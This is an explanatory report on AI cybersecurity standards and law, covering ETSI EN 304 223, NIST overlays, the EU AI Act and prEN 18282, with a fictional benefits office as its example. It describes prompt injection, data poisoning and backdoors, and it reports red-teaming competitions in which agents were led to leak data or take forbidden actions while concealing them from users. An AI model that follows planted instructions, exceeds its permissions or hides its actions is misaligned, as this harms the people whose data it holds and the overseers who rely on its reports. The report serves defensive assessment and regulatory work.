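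Britain had used the same route before for connected household devices, such as cameras and smart speakers. It published a voluntary code for them in 2018, which ETSI made a specification in 2019 and a European Standard in 2020. Since April 2024, British law has required manufacturers to meet three of the code's thirteen main points. Those three concern easily guessed default passwords, a public contact for reporting flaws, and how long security updates will continue. All three are fairly easy to check from outside. If AI follows the same path, ETSI's requirement to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy seems more likely to become law than its requirement to design systems that withstand attack.

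### Thirteen principles, 72 provisions

The European Standard has 13 principles, which ETSI (2025) divided into 72 trackable items when it published the specification. A provision with "shall" is a requirement, and one with "should" is a recommendation. The table counts a provision under "shall" if any part of it uses that word, and four of the provisions counted this way also contain "should".

| Phase | Principle | "Shall" | "Should" only |
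|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats and risks | 4 | 1 |
| | 2. Design for security as well as function | 8 | 1 |
| | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | 5 | 2 |
| | 4. Enable human responsibility | 1 | 4 |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | 6 | 1 |
| | 6. Secure the infrastructure | 5 | 1 |
| | 7. Secure the supply chain | 6 | 0 |
| | 8. Document data, models and prompts | 3 | 3 |
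| | 9. Test and evaluate | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates, patches and mitigations | 2 | 2 |
| | 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | 1 | 3 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **49** | **23** |

ETSI is strict about suppliers, inventories and access, which security teams already know how to manage, but much more lenient about monitoring and testing the model itself. For example, it requires system operators to keep logs but only recommends that they analyse them. An organisation could therefore conform even if nobody read the log that recorded an attack.

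The provisions are also spread unevenly across phases, with 57 of the 72 in design and development and eight in maintenance. A company building a new model will have many to apply, but a town office that bought its AI assistant two years ago may find that most of them cover decisions made by others.

ETSI (2026) and the introduction to the standard both list indirect prompt injection among the risks that make AI different, but it does not appear in any of the 72 provisions. The provision on threat modelling lists data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference, so a reader who works only from the provisions could miss the attack that matters most to the fictional benefits office. ETSI does require systems to withstand "adversarial AI attacks", and its definition of an adversarial attack covers specially crafted inputs, which can include a planted instruction.

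### What some of the provisions require

Threat modelling means identifying who might attack a system and how, then addressing those threats. ETSI requires developers and system operators to do this and to repeat it whenever someone adds or changes a setting, which is stricter than a yearly review. If the benefits office's contractor switched on a feature that let the model read images directly, the analysis would be due again that day, because a letter could now carry instructions that the text-conversion program would never have picked up. Developers also have to manage the risk from functions that a system doesn't need. ETSI gives the example of a model that handles several kinds of input in a product that uses only one.

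An AI system that connects to other systems shall have only the permissions its function requires, and someone shall assess the risk of those permissions. The benefits office fails this provision today because its service account can read every case file, even though it answers only one email at a time.

Developers and system operators shall also "re-run evaluations on released models that they intend on using". A supplier's published results describe the model as the supplier tested it, perhaps with other instructions and safeguards, and a downloaded copy may have changed since. However, ETSI only recommends that developers share their findings, so an operator may be unable to get the tests it is required to re-run. The benefits office could serve the purpose of the provision by using the contractor's set of invented emails, though this would not repeat the model company's own tests.

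Developers shall record how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it. ETSI recommends noting each page's web address and the date and time of collection. Suppose a researcher reports that a popular website carried poisoned pages from 3 to 10 January. A developer whose records show a visit on 5 January knows that the poisoned text is probably in its data. The address alone would not show whether the visit fell within those dates. The records don't help find poisoning that nobody has reported, and they can't remove a backdoor from a finished model. ETSI acknowledges the first limit, since it expects poisoning to be discovered after training "if at all".

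ETSI recommends, but does not require, that developers treat a major update as a new model and test it again, because the new version can behave quite differently. It does not define "major". Operators have a stronger duty if an updated model counts as a released model that they intend to use. On that reading, they shall re-run evaluations on it and tell end-users before the change. ETSI also recommends that developers offer previews and versioned APIs, which let a customer stay on the old model while it tests the new one. The office should ask for both in its contract, because otherwise the company could replace the model before the office has tested its replacement.

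When a developer cannot fix a threat, it must tell the system operator, who must tell the end-users. This requirement suits prompt injection, which no supplier can currently rule out. At the benefits office, the model company would warn the manager, who would warn the caseworkers. The warning would not reach claimants, although those whose addresses might leak have at least as much interest in hearing it.

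### Cost and risk tolerance inside a baseline

ETSI requires system operators to apply controls to the risks they have identified, but lets them take into account the cost of each control and their own "corporate risk tolerance". Each organisation therefore decides what the requirement involves, although a baseline is supposed to be the same for everyone.

For example, suppose two offices use identical assistants, and each estimates that password theft would cost it an average of €20,000 a year. If one accepts losses of up to €5,000 from any single risk, it has to act. If the other accepts up to €25,000, it can also satisfy this provision by writing down its reasoning and doing nothing more.

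The flexibility is reasonable because ETSI wrote the standard for developers and operators of every size, and a rule that ignored cost would be either too expensive for a village library or too weak for a bank. Organisations also weigh cost whether or not a standard allows it, and their decisions are easier to challenge when they are written down.

The objection is that "corporate" risk tolerance concerns losses to the organisation. The danger to a woman hiding from her former partner is a corporate loss only if it leads to compensation or bad publicity. An operator could ignore the danger to her and still comply with the text.

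Most of the 49 "shall" provisions have no cost clause. The office that tolerates more risk must still limit its service account's permissions, because that rule does not depend on risk tolerance. On this reading, the standard sets fixed minimum requirements, and cost and risk tolerance govern only the controls added beyond them. This is the sensible interpretation, and it resembles ANSSI's method, which combines fixed rules with risk estimates. However, ETSI does not state it explicitly, and an organisation that wanted to save money could argue that the cost clause affects how every other provision should be read.

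A buyer can avoid the problem by asking a supplier for a list of the risks it decided to accept and its reasons for accepting them, as well as a statement of conformity.

### Checking conformance

Hall describes the European Standard as turning principles into "clear, testable requirements". That is true of some requirements, but others contain words such as "proportionate", "thorough" and "where possible", which two honest assessors could interpret differently. The UK government left verification out of its implementation guide because, it said, standards bodies have their own process for it and the assurance industry has a part to play.

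ETSI's companion document, TS 104 216, is meant to guide conformance assessment. The introduction to EN 304 223 already refers readers to it for guidance on evaluating and validating AI systems, but techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reported in January 2026 that it was still in development. Until a common method is in use, a claim of conformance to EN 304 223 rests on the assessor's own reading of the provisions.

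The companion document for household devices, TS 103 701, illustrates how such a method can work. The manufacturer lists the provisions it claims to meet and supplies the details a tester will need. The tester first checks whether the design, as described, would satisfy each provision, and then whether the product matches the description. The same approach applied to the AI standard would produce some results that are much more conclusive than others.

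| Provision | A possible check | What the result would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a vulnerability disclosure policy | Look for it on the website | A clear yes or no |
| Control attacks through the API | Send requests faster than the stated limit | Whether the limit works |
| Give the AI system only the permissions it needs | Sign in as the assistant and open an unrelated case file | A clear answer, once someone has defined the need |
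| Design the system to withstand adversarial attacks | Attack it many times | How often those attacks worked |

The provision in the last row is the hardest to assess because the standard sets no figure for how much resistance is enough. The provision cannot mean complete resistance, since ETSI writes that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems after an organisation has applied controls.

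A certificate can also go out of date, because it describes a system on one day. ETSI has published a separate specification, TS 104 008, for continuous conformity assessment, in which an organisation automatically collects and reports evidence while the system runs. This would help with things a program can check, such as whether an account's permissions have grown, but would be less useful for anything that needs judgement.

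Certification would not settle an organisation's legal position either. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) treats the European Standard as certifiable but not directly connected to the AI Act's harmonised standards programme, which has its own draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282. The paper also notes that nobody had published a mapping between the two. A company that wants to meet both has to work out for itself which evidence it can reuse.

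### NIST's overlays and MITRE's SAFE-AI

American federal agencies choose security controls from a NIST catalogue, SP 800-53. An overlay is a selection from that catalogue, adapted to one kind of system. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for AI, covering generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and the work of AI developers. They are more specific than the Cyber AI Profile described earlier, which lists outcomes and leaves the choice of controls open.

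SAFE-AI, the MITRE framework with interview questions for assessors, starts from the same catalogue. It divides a system into its environment, AI platform, model and data, and identifies the threats to each part and the existing controls that those threats affect. An agency whose assessor already checks access control can then add questions about AI to the same visit.

Both approaches suit organisations that already use the NIST catalogue. The benefits office does not, and it would gain little from learning a catalogue of about a thousand controls and enhancements to protect one assistant. The ETSI provisions are a more manageable list for that office.

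### Attack success rate

ETSI's standard requires developers to test what they release and operators to test a system before they deploy it. It recommends independent testers but does not require them. It also does not specify how many attacks to try or what result is good enough, so the value of a test depends largely on what its figures mean.

The usual figure is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

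Someone has to define what counts as a successful attack, because the same test can produce different success rates. Suppose the contractor sends the assistant 1,000 emails with planted instructions, and ten of the drafts contain an address that should not be there. The success rate against the assistant alone is 1%. If caseworkers notice and stop seven of the ten drafts, the rate for the office as a whole is 0.3%. Both figures are correct, but a supplier will probably prefer the lower one.

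An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Success rate for one attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
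| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |

A supplier's advertised claim that its product stops 99% of attacks may be true even if a patient attacker will probably defeat the product in an afternoon.

The formula assumes that p is constant and that attempts are independent. Adaptive attackers break these assumptions because they learn from earlier attempts, dropping wording that failed and building on wording that got a partial answer. If the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each attempt, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 99.8%, compared with 63% if the chance stays at 1%.

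Differences between targets, by contrast, make repeated attempts less successful than the formula predicts. Suppose an agent always falls for planted instructions in one task out of a hundred and never in the other 99. The average success rate is again 1%, but an attacker interested in a particular task will either succeed on the first attempt or never succeed, so a hundred attempts are no better than one. The formula is a fair warning about the risk of repeated attempts, but it predicts exact figures poorly, so testers who want the success rate over 100 attempts should measure it by making 100 attempts.

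The office can also reduce k. If it blocks a sender after five suspicious messages, an attacker with a 1% chance per message has about a 5% chance overall. This limit is less effective than it looks because anyone can buy access to the model. The man looking for his former partner could open his own account, practise on the same model all week, and send the office only the message that worked best. His rehearsal would be imperfect because he would not know the office's system prompt or see its case files, but he would still learn which messages are more likely to work.

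Even if the contractor tries 200 planted emails and none works, the true success rate could still be about 1.5%, since at that rate there would be no successes in 200 attempts about one time in twenty. At 1.5%, an attacker who made fifty attempts would have a 53% chance of succeeding at least once. This estimate applies only to attacks like the 200 in the test, not to methods the contractor never thought of.

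### What public competitions found

Developers can discover attacks they never thought of by paying outsiders to red-team a system, which means trying to break it with permission. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports on the largest public red-teaming exercise with AI agents, which took place in March and April 2025 on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan AI.

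The organisers tested 22 agents based on leading models of the time in 44 realistic scenarios, giving them simulated tools and rules to follow. Nearly 2,000 people competed for prizes by trying to make the agents break those rules, for example by revealing confidential data or taking a forbidden action. They made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 succeeded.

That is a success rate of a little over 3%, which might not alarm a manager on its own. Zou and colleagues then collected the most effective attacks into a fixed test and ran it on 19 models. Nearly all the agents broke the rules in most scenarios within 10 to 100 attempts, and attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer.

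The competition is a better measure of what determined people can do than of what will probably happen to a town office next year. Its participants were skilled, motivated and free to fail thousands of times without consequences, whereas a real attacker may give up or get caught. The tools were also simulated, and the models are now old.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later competition that was closer to the benefits office's problem. In it, 464 participants attacked 13 models through outside material such as emails and documents. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Participants made about 272,000 attempts across 41 scenarios and succeeded 8,648 times, again about 3%. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5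 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The concealment rule matters for anyone who relies on human approval, because a caseworker who reads each draft can catch a strange sentence but not an action that leaves the draft looking normal. The current assistant takes no such actions, but the agent that the office was considering would, since it could change bank details.

### The same model in two settings

Developers publish some of their own results in system cards, which accompany a new model and describe how the company tested it. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the agent that cancelled a stranger's gym class, is unusually informative because it gives rates for repeated attempts.

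A single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen with extended reasoning on and no added safeguards. With 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6%, which Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced to 57.1%. In a more restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded against the same model, even with 200 attempts and no added safeguards.

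If each attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded well before the two hundredth. The measured success rate of 78.6% is lower, presumably because every attempt failed in some scenarios. This is the effect of uneven targets described above, and it outweighed whatever the attacker learned from earlier attempts.

The gap between the two settings is more useful to an assessor. A buyer who read only the coding result would think the problem was solved, but might refuse to use the model for anything after reading only the screen result. Neither figure necessarily applies to an assistant that drafts letters about housing support. Anthropic has since released newer models, so a buyer today needs figures for the version on offer, in the setting closest to the intended use.

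A company that tests its own product has the same incentives as any organisation that assesses itself, and it chooses the scenarios, the attacker and when to stop. Publishing a figure as unflattering as 78.6% is some evidence of candour, but it also makes comparisons with less open competitors unfair to the company. Buyers can correct for this by asking every supplier for an adaptive attacker's success rate after one attempt and after at least 100.

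### Whether anyone can validate an agent

The six agencies' 2026 guidance on AI agents warns that present evaluation methods make reliable validation nearly impossible. If validation means establishing that an agent will behave safely in any situation it meets, the results above support that warning. Every model in both competitions failed, failure rates varied greatly with the setting, and a test that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety against methods the testers didn't use. The gym agent also did harm when nobody was attacking it, which a test made up entirely of attacks would not have covered.

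Testing is still useful despite this warning. A single successful attack proves that a weakness exists, regardless of any concerns about independence. Tests can also help buyers choose between models. A difference between 0.5% and 8.5% across thousands of attempts is far too large to be luck, even if neither figure predicts what will happen in the buyer's own office. Repeating the same test after an update can reveal that the new version is worse than the old one.

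Organisations can also move some of their protection to places where testing is more conclusive. Suppose the benefits office wants to be sure that a planted instruction cannot extract a claimant's home address. Sending the assistant thousands of hostile emails would only give an estimate of how often the attack succeeds. If the program removes the address field before it builds the prompt, the contractor can check the logged prompts for the field. A landlord's letter that mentions the street will still sometimes get through, but the contractor can search for that too. The results of these checks still hold when the company replaces the model.

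## Cybersecurity requirements in European Union law

The ETSI standard is voluntary, but Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. The Act gives no figure for this level, so providers, standards bodies and authorities have to work out what it means in practice.

### Which systems are high-risk

Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws, such as the one on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. Software that looks for tumours in hospital scans is a typical example. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this group slightly. A feature that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety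 component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

Annex III lists sensitive uses, including biometric identification, hiring, law enforcement and decisions about public benefits. A provider can claim an exemption if its system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow preparatory task. The provider must write down its reasons before launch and register the system in an EU database.

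The fictional benefits office's assistant probably falls outside Annex III because it drafts letters and does not evaluate anyone's claim. That could change if the office let it recommend approval or refusal. Suppose the office also orders a ranking system, trained on 50,000 past decisions, that scores each housing claim by how likely the claimant is to qualify. This system would be high-risk, and the exemption would not apply because the system profiles individuals.

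Most of the duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under their own name. If the office runs the ranking system under its own name, it may be the provider, even though a contractor wrote all the code.

### What Article 15 requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces the full text, which separates robustness (errors and faults) from cybersecurity (attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities). Security measures must suit "the relevant circumstances and the risks", so a ranking system that claimants can reach through a public website would need stronger protection against repeated probing than one that only six caseworkers can use.

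Paragraph 5 also calls for measures, "where appropriate", against weaknesses specific to AI. It lists data poisoning, model poisoning (here, tampering with pre-trained components used in training), evasion and confidentiality attacks, as well as model flaws, which are not attacks.

The list in paragraph 5 omits prompt injection, although a planted instruction is arguably an input designed to make the model err. The wording is unclear in other places too. The list includes confidentiality attacks, yet copying a model does not alter its use, outputs or performance. It is also unclear whether paragraph 5 covers a caseworker who jailbreaks the office's assistant, because the caseworker is an authorised user.

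### The Joint Research Centre's reading

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, analysed the proposed AI Act before legislators agreed on the final text. Its report, *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), concludes that the provider has to make the complete system secure, and that the Act sets no separate cybersecurity requirement for individual parts such as the model. The provider should carry out a security risk assessment based on the system's design, then combine established security practices with controls specific to AI. This work continues for as long as the system is in use.

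Under this reading, a provider can make up for a weak model with protection elsewhere in the system. For example, an altered payslip might easily fool the ranking model, but it gains the claimant nothing if the office checks every claimed wage against tax records before scoring the claim. The system could then comply despite the weak model.

The Joint Research Centre adds that this will not always work, and that some high-risk systems based on emerging AI technologies may be unable to comply. A provider could not lawfully put a non-compliant system on the market. David C of Britain's NCSC similarly advises that some tasks may be unsuitable for a language model.

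### The draft cybersecurity standard, step by step

CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's standards bodies, are turning paragraph 5 into a procedure. Their draft standard prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), covers only cybersecurity specific to AI and leaves conventional security to other standards. A provider could therefore follow it fully and still make the mistake some users of Ray made, leaving a server open to the internet.

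The draft has seven main steps. The examples apply them to the ranking system.

1. **Circumstances.** The provider describes the system's purpose, assets and surroundings. Here, the past decisions are an asset, and the contractor retrains the model every three months.
2. **Vulnerabilities.** The provider looks for weaknesses specific to AI. New decisions enter the training data automatically, and nobody checks them.
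3. **Threats.** The provider identifies who or what could exploit the weaknesses. A fraud ring might bribe a caseworker to record false approvals.
4. **Relevant risks.** The provider works out which combinations matter and whether to accept them. False approvals could push fraudulent claims up the queue and delay rent money for genuine claimants.
5. **Measures.** The provider chooses measures for each risk that needs them.
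6. **Tests.** The provider checks that the measures work, and repeats the tests after certain events in the life cycle. The contractor could add false approvals to a copy of the training data and see how far the rankings move.
7. **Documentation.** The provider records all of this, so that an outsider can trace each measure back to a threat and a vulnerability.

With France's EBIOS method, assessors identify possible attackers before they examine technical weaknesses, whereas this procedure starts with the weaknesses. Starting there suits engineers who know their model well, but they may overlook an attacker with an unusual motive, such as the man looking for his former partner.

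CEN and CENELEC define direct and indirect prompt injection, which is an improvement on Article 15. However, they give each of the five weaknesses from paragraph 5 its own set of measures, while covering threats to generative AI together in about one page. A company that builds products on a language model will probably also need other guidance, such as the NIST attack taxonomy.

The draft also lets a provider use alternative measures when a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if it justifies the choice in the technical documentation. This is more lenient than the Joint Research Centre's warning that some systems may be unable to comply. The exception is sensible for techniques that barely exist, but a provider could also use it to avoid an expensive measure, and an authority would have to decide whether the justification was adequate.

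### Prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control

Article 15 calls for measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks, and the draft groups its measures under the same five verbs. CEN and CENELEC define detection as identifying an actual or attempted attack, and control as limiting or managing the consequences over time. The table applies the five verbs to the fraud ring's false approvals, using examples that do not come from the draft.

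| Verb | Aim | Possible measure for the ranking system |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Stop the attack from succeeding | A second caseworker confirms each decision before it enters the training data |
| Detect | Notice the attack | A monthly report flags any caseworker whose approvals suddenly rise |
| Respond | Act as soon as someone notices | The office stops using the rankings and handles claims in order of arrival |
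| Resolve | Remove the cause | The contractor deletes the false approvals and retrains the model |
| Control | Limit the consequences | A caseworker decides every claim, whatever its rank |

Suppose prevention stops 90% of attempts and detection catches 80% of the rest, so 2% get past both. Because nobody knows about those attacks, nobody will respond to them or resolve them, and only the control measure still helps. This matters particularly for poisoning, since a backdoor can look like an ordinary pattern in the data.

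The draft's definition of data poisoning is broader than the one used by ANSSI and its partners because it includes data that a system retrieves while running. It therefore covers tampering with the office's store of benefit rules, which the agencies' definition does not. An organisation that uses both documents should note which definition it uses, or it may count the same incident twice or miss it entirely.

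### Who decides what risk is acceptable

The results of the cybersecurity draft feed into a wider risk management process described in a second draft, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026). The cybersecurity draft does not set up a risk management system of its own. Under prEN 18228, the provider identifies hazards, including those from foreseeable misuse, estimates the probability and severity of harm, reduces the risks and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider then keeps collecting information after the AI system is on the market.

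This second draft covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and states that it is not for managing risks faced by organisations. A provider therefore could not dismiss the danger to a woman in hiding because the company's own loss would be small, as ETSI's clause on risk tolerance might allow. The cybersecurity draft is less consistent. Its introduction mentions harm to safety, health and fundamental rights, but a note to its definition of cybersecurity risk refers to harm "to an organization".

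CEN and CENELEC require providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but do not specify a level. Two providers of similar ranking systems could therefore choose different limits and both follow the standard. Providers must at least have a process for setting their criteria, which makes it easier to spot a limit chosen for convenience.

### From draft to legal effect

DIN, the German standards body, published the draft standard prEN 18282 for public enquiry in Germany on 15 May 2026 and accepted comments until 15 July (DIN, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). In June, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* listed 12 January 2027 as the standard's publication date. In November 2026, StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* still listed the standard under its draft number. There seems to be no public announcement of the enquiry's result or of the standard's adoption.

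The standard would need more than adoption to have legal effect. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews whether a published standard matches the Act, then cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Providers who follow a cited standard get a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities initially assume they comply. The Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* limits this presumption to the requirements that the standard covers, so following prEN 18282 would not create a presumption that a provider's conventional security complies.

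One standard for the Act, EN 18286, has already completed this process. It covers quality management, the internal procedures a provider uses to keep its work up to standard. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard published in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October. If the cybersecurity standard appeared in January 2027 and took the same three months to gain legal effect, providers could rely on it from about April.

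CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided, as an exceptional measure, to speed up some AI standards by letting them skip the final vote after a positive enquiry. Comments from the enquiry then go into the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, its first edition could still contain a mistake that somebody pointed out in June 2026.

### Internal control and outside assessment

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, the provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements. Under the internal control procedure, the provider does this itself by checking its quality management system, comparing the technical documentation with the requirements, and confirming that the design process and later monitoring match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity. The alternative is an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved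 for the work.

| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III, except biometrics | The provider |
| Annex III, biometrics | The provider, if it has fully applied cited standards or the Commission's own common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| Annex I products | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body |

The ranking system would therefore go through internal control, and no outsider would have to test it before launch. All the weaknesses of self-assessment described earlier apply, including the provider's interest in a good result. But a false answer has more serious consequences than it would on a voluntary checklist. Authorities can demand the documentation, and the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for companies that fail in their duties as providers. Each member state decides whether public bodies can be fined.

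Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. The European Parliament and Council kept this option for products that contain high-risk AI, but only for manufacturers who also apply cited standards or common specifications for all the AI Act's requirements on high-risk systems, including cybersecurity. If no cited standard or common specification covers cybersecurity when the rules take effect, these manufacturers will have to use a notified body.

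There may also be a shortage of qualified assessors. To ease it, notified bodies already approved under product law can assess AI systems for 18 months from 27 July 2026, provided they meet certain conditions. They must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. However, a body experienced in testing medical equipment will not necessarily know how to test a model for poisoning.

### Certificates and the Cyber Resilience Act

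A provider can also use evidence obtained under other EU cybersecurity laws. Under Article 42 of the AI Act, a system with a certificate from a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 that the certificate covers.

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software products. If a high-risk AI system meets that Act's essential requirements, authorities treat it as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. The European Parliament and Council copied this rule from the Cyber Resilience Act into the AI Act in 2026 to make it easier to find.

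The rule saves a manufacturer from proving the same thing twice. For example, evidence that a product has secure updates and no default passwords can count under both laws. The declaration still has to show the level of protection that Article 15 requires, so a general software assessment that doesn't consider data poisoning is unlikely to be enough. The rule also covers only cybersecurity, so the AI Act's other duties, such as human oversight, still apply.

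The Cyber Resilience Act's assessment procedure applies to the cybersecurity of certain products that it classes as important or critical, even where the AI Act would allow internal control. An outside body may then have to check the product's security, while the provider assesses everything else.

### When the duties apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and a year later for Annex I products. The European Parliament and Council postponed them because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are:

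- 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, such as the benefits office's ranking system
- 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, such as medical software

The Omnibus moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime, and the Commission has to write equivalent rules into the EU's machinery law by 2 August 2028.

A system already on the market before the date its requirements apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a company that sells one unit in November 2027 can keep selling identical units for years. This spares providers from reassessing products that customers already own, but it rewards those who launch early and then change as little as possible, even though old designs are often most in need of better security. The 2024 text of the Act limits the exemption for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August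 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The Omnibus does not settle whether a new model counts as a significant change. Replacing the model inside the ranking system in 2028 looks significant, because a new model can behave very differently. A small security fix probably is not, and it would be perverse if a provider avoided installing one for fear of losing the exemption.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

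Large language models can serve many purposes, so the Act regulates them separately from the systems that other companies build with them. A general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities could cause harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk must ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The developer must also evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, and report serious incidents.

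These duties have applied since August 2025; the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules but not these. They mainly protect the model from theft and tampering. A company could guard its parameters well and still sell a model that follows instructions planted in an email. The benefits office therefore can't treat its supplier's compliance with Article 55 as evidence that its own assistant is secure.

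Developers can use an EU code of practice to show that they comply. The European Parliament and Council note that such codes have limited legal effect and, unlike cited standards, give no presumption of conformity.

A provider that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model needs information that only the model's developer has. The Act requires the two to agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the developer will supply. For the ranking system, the office or its contractor could use this agreement to ask for attack test results and advance notice of changes to the model.

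### Is "appropriate" too vague to enforce?

Critics argue that providers can't follow a rule with no measurable threshold, and authorities can't enforce it. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes tests for deciding which measures are appropriate, which suggests that the Act doesn't make this clear.

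Two competing high-risk systems could have attack success rates as far apart as those of the best and worst models in the prompt injection competition described earlier, and Article 15 would not establish whether either rate was acceptable. The Act requires the instructions for use to state a system's level of cybersecurity but does not specify a unit, so the two providers could describe their results in ways that a buyer cannot compare.

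Standards will only partly define the word, because they make it possible to enforce a process but leave the threshold largely open. Under prEN 18282, an authority could ask for the list of threats, the poisoning tests and the reasons for each measure, and a provider with nothing to show would clearly be in difficulty. However, the draft's clause on acceptance criteria takes up only part of a page, so it can hardly contain pass thresholds for every kind of system, and prEN 18228 leaves the acceptable level of risk to the provider.

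Relying on standards also gives their drafters considerable influence over what the law means in practice. The European Ombudsman has questioned the Commission about how transparent and inclusive the drafting is. A claimant whose address might leak has a stake in the standards but is unlikely to join the technical committee that drafts them.

A fixed number in the Act would have the same drawback as a universal pass mark for questionnaires. Attackers' methods would also change faster than legislators could amend the Act, and providers might tune their systems to pass one particular test.

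Data protection law offers some evidence that authorities can enforce a vague standard. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also requires "appropriate" security, and in 2020 the British regulator, which still applied that regulation, fined British Airways £20 million after attackers obtained the data of more than 400,000 customers. The regulator found that the airline could have prevented the attack with measures available at the time. It could cite well-established precautions, such as multi-factor authentication, and a breach that had already happened. An authority acting against a high-risk AI system before any attack would have a harder case, because specialists do not yet agree on how much resistance to poisoning or planted instructions a careful provider should achieve.

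## Security as one part of trustworthy AI

Security is one of several qualities that policymakers want from AI systems. Article 15 of the AI Act groups it with accuracy and robustness, and international frameworks add fairness, privacy, safety and others under the heading of "trustworthy AI". These qualities often support one another, but a measure that improves one can damage another.

### Five properties that can fail separately

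People often use "security", "robustness", "safety", "reliability" and "privacy" almost interchangeably. The definitions below are close to those in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. In each example, only one property fails.

| Property | A system has it if it | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Security | withstands deliberate attacks on confidentiality, integrity or availability | A competitor copies a weather model's parameters from a badly protected server. The forecasts stay as good as before, and the model contains no personal data. |
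| Robustness | keeps working well when inputs or surroundings differ from what its builders expected | A program reads flat scans correctly but not photographs taken at an angle. It passes those to a clerk, who types them in. |
| Safety | does not endanger people, property or the environment | A warehouse robot always drives at the speed in its specification, which is too fast for the people working beside it. |
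| Reliability | does its job for a stated time under expected conditions | A program that sorts letters crashes twice a week, whatever is in the post. Clerks sort by hand until it restarts. |
| Privacy | uses personal data only in ways that respect the people concerned | An office trains a model on claimants' medical letters without telling them. Nobody unauthorised ever sees the letters. |

Incidents often involve more than one kind of failure. If a claimant alters a payslip so that a program misreads the wage, that is a security failure because the change was deliberate, and also a robustness failure because a small change was enough to cause the error. A crease in the paper could cause the same misreading without an attacker. The same extra training might fix both problems, but only the deliberate change gives the benefits office a reason to look for other altered payslips.

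Safety and security are the hardest pair to separate. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), from the American advocacy group Center for AI Policy, describes safety as preventing harm in general, while security often implies an adversary. The paper responded to the British government's decision to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which would concentrate on harms with a clear perpetrator, such as cyberattacks and fraud, and leave out bias. The group objected that this was like worrying only about who is flying an aeroplane and ignoring whether it works.

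### Where the main frameworks put security

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, in 2019 and last revised it in 2024. The fourth of its five principles covers robustness, security and safety together. Under this principle, AI systems should work appropriately in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions, without posing "unreasonable" risks. The recommendation is a political commitment, not law, and 47 jurisdictions endorse its principles, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*.

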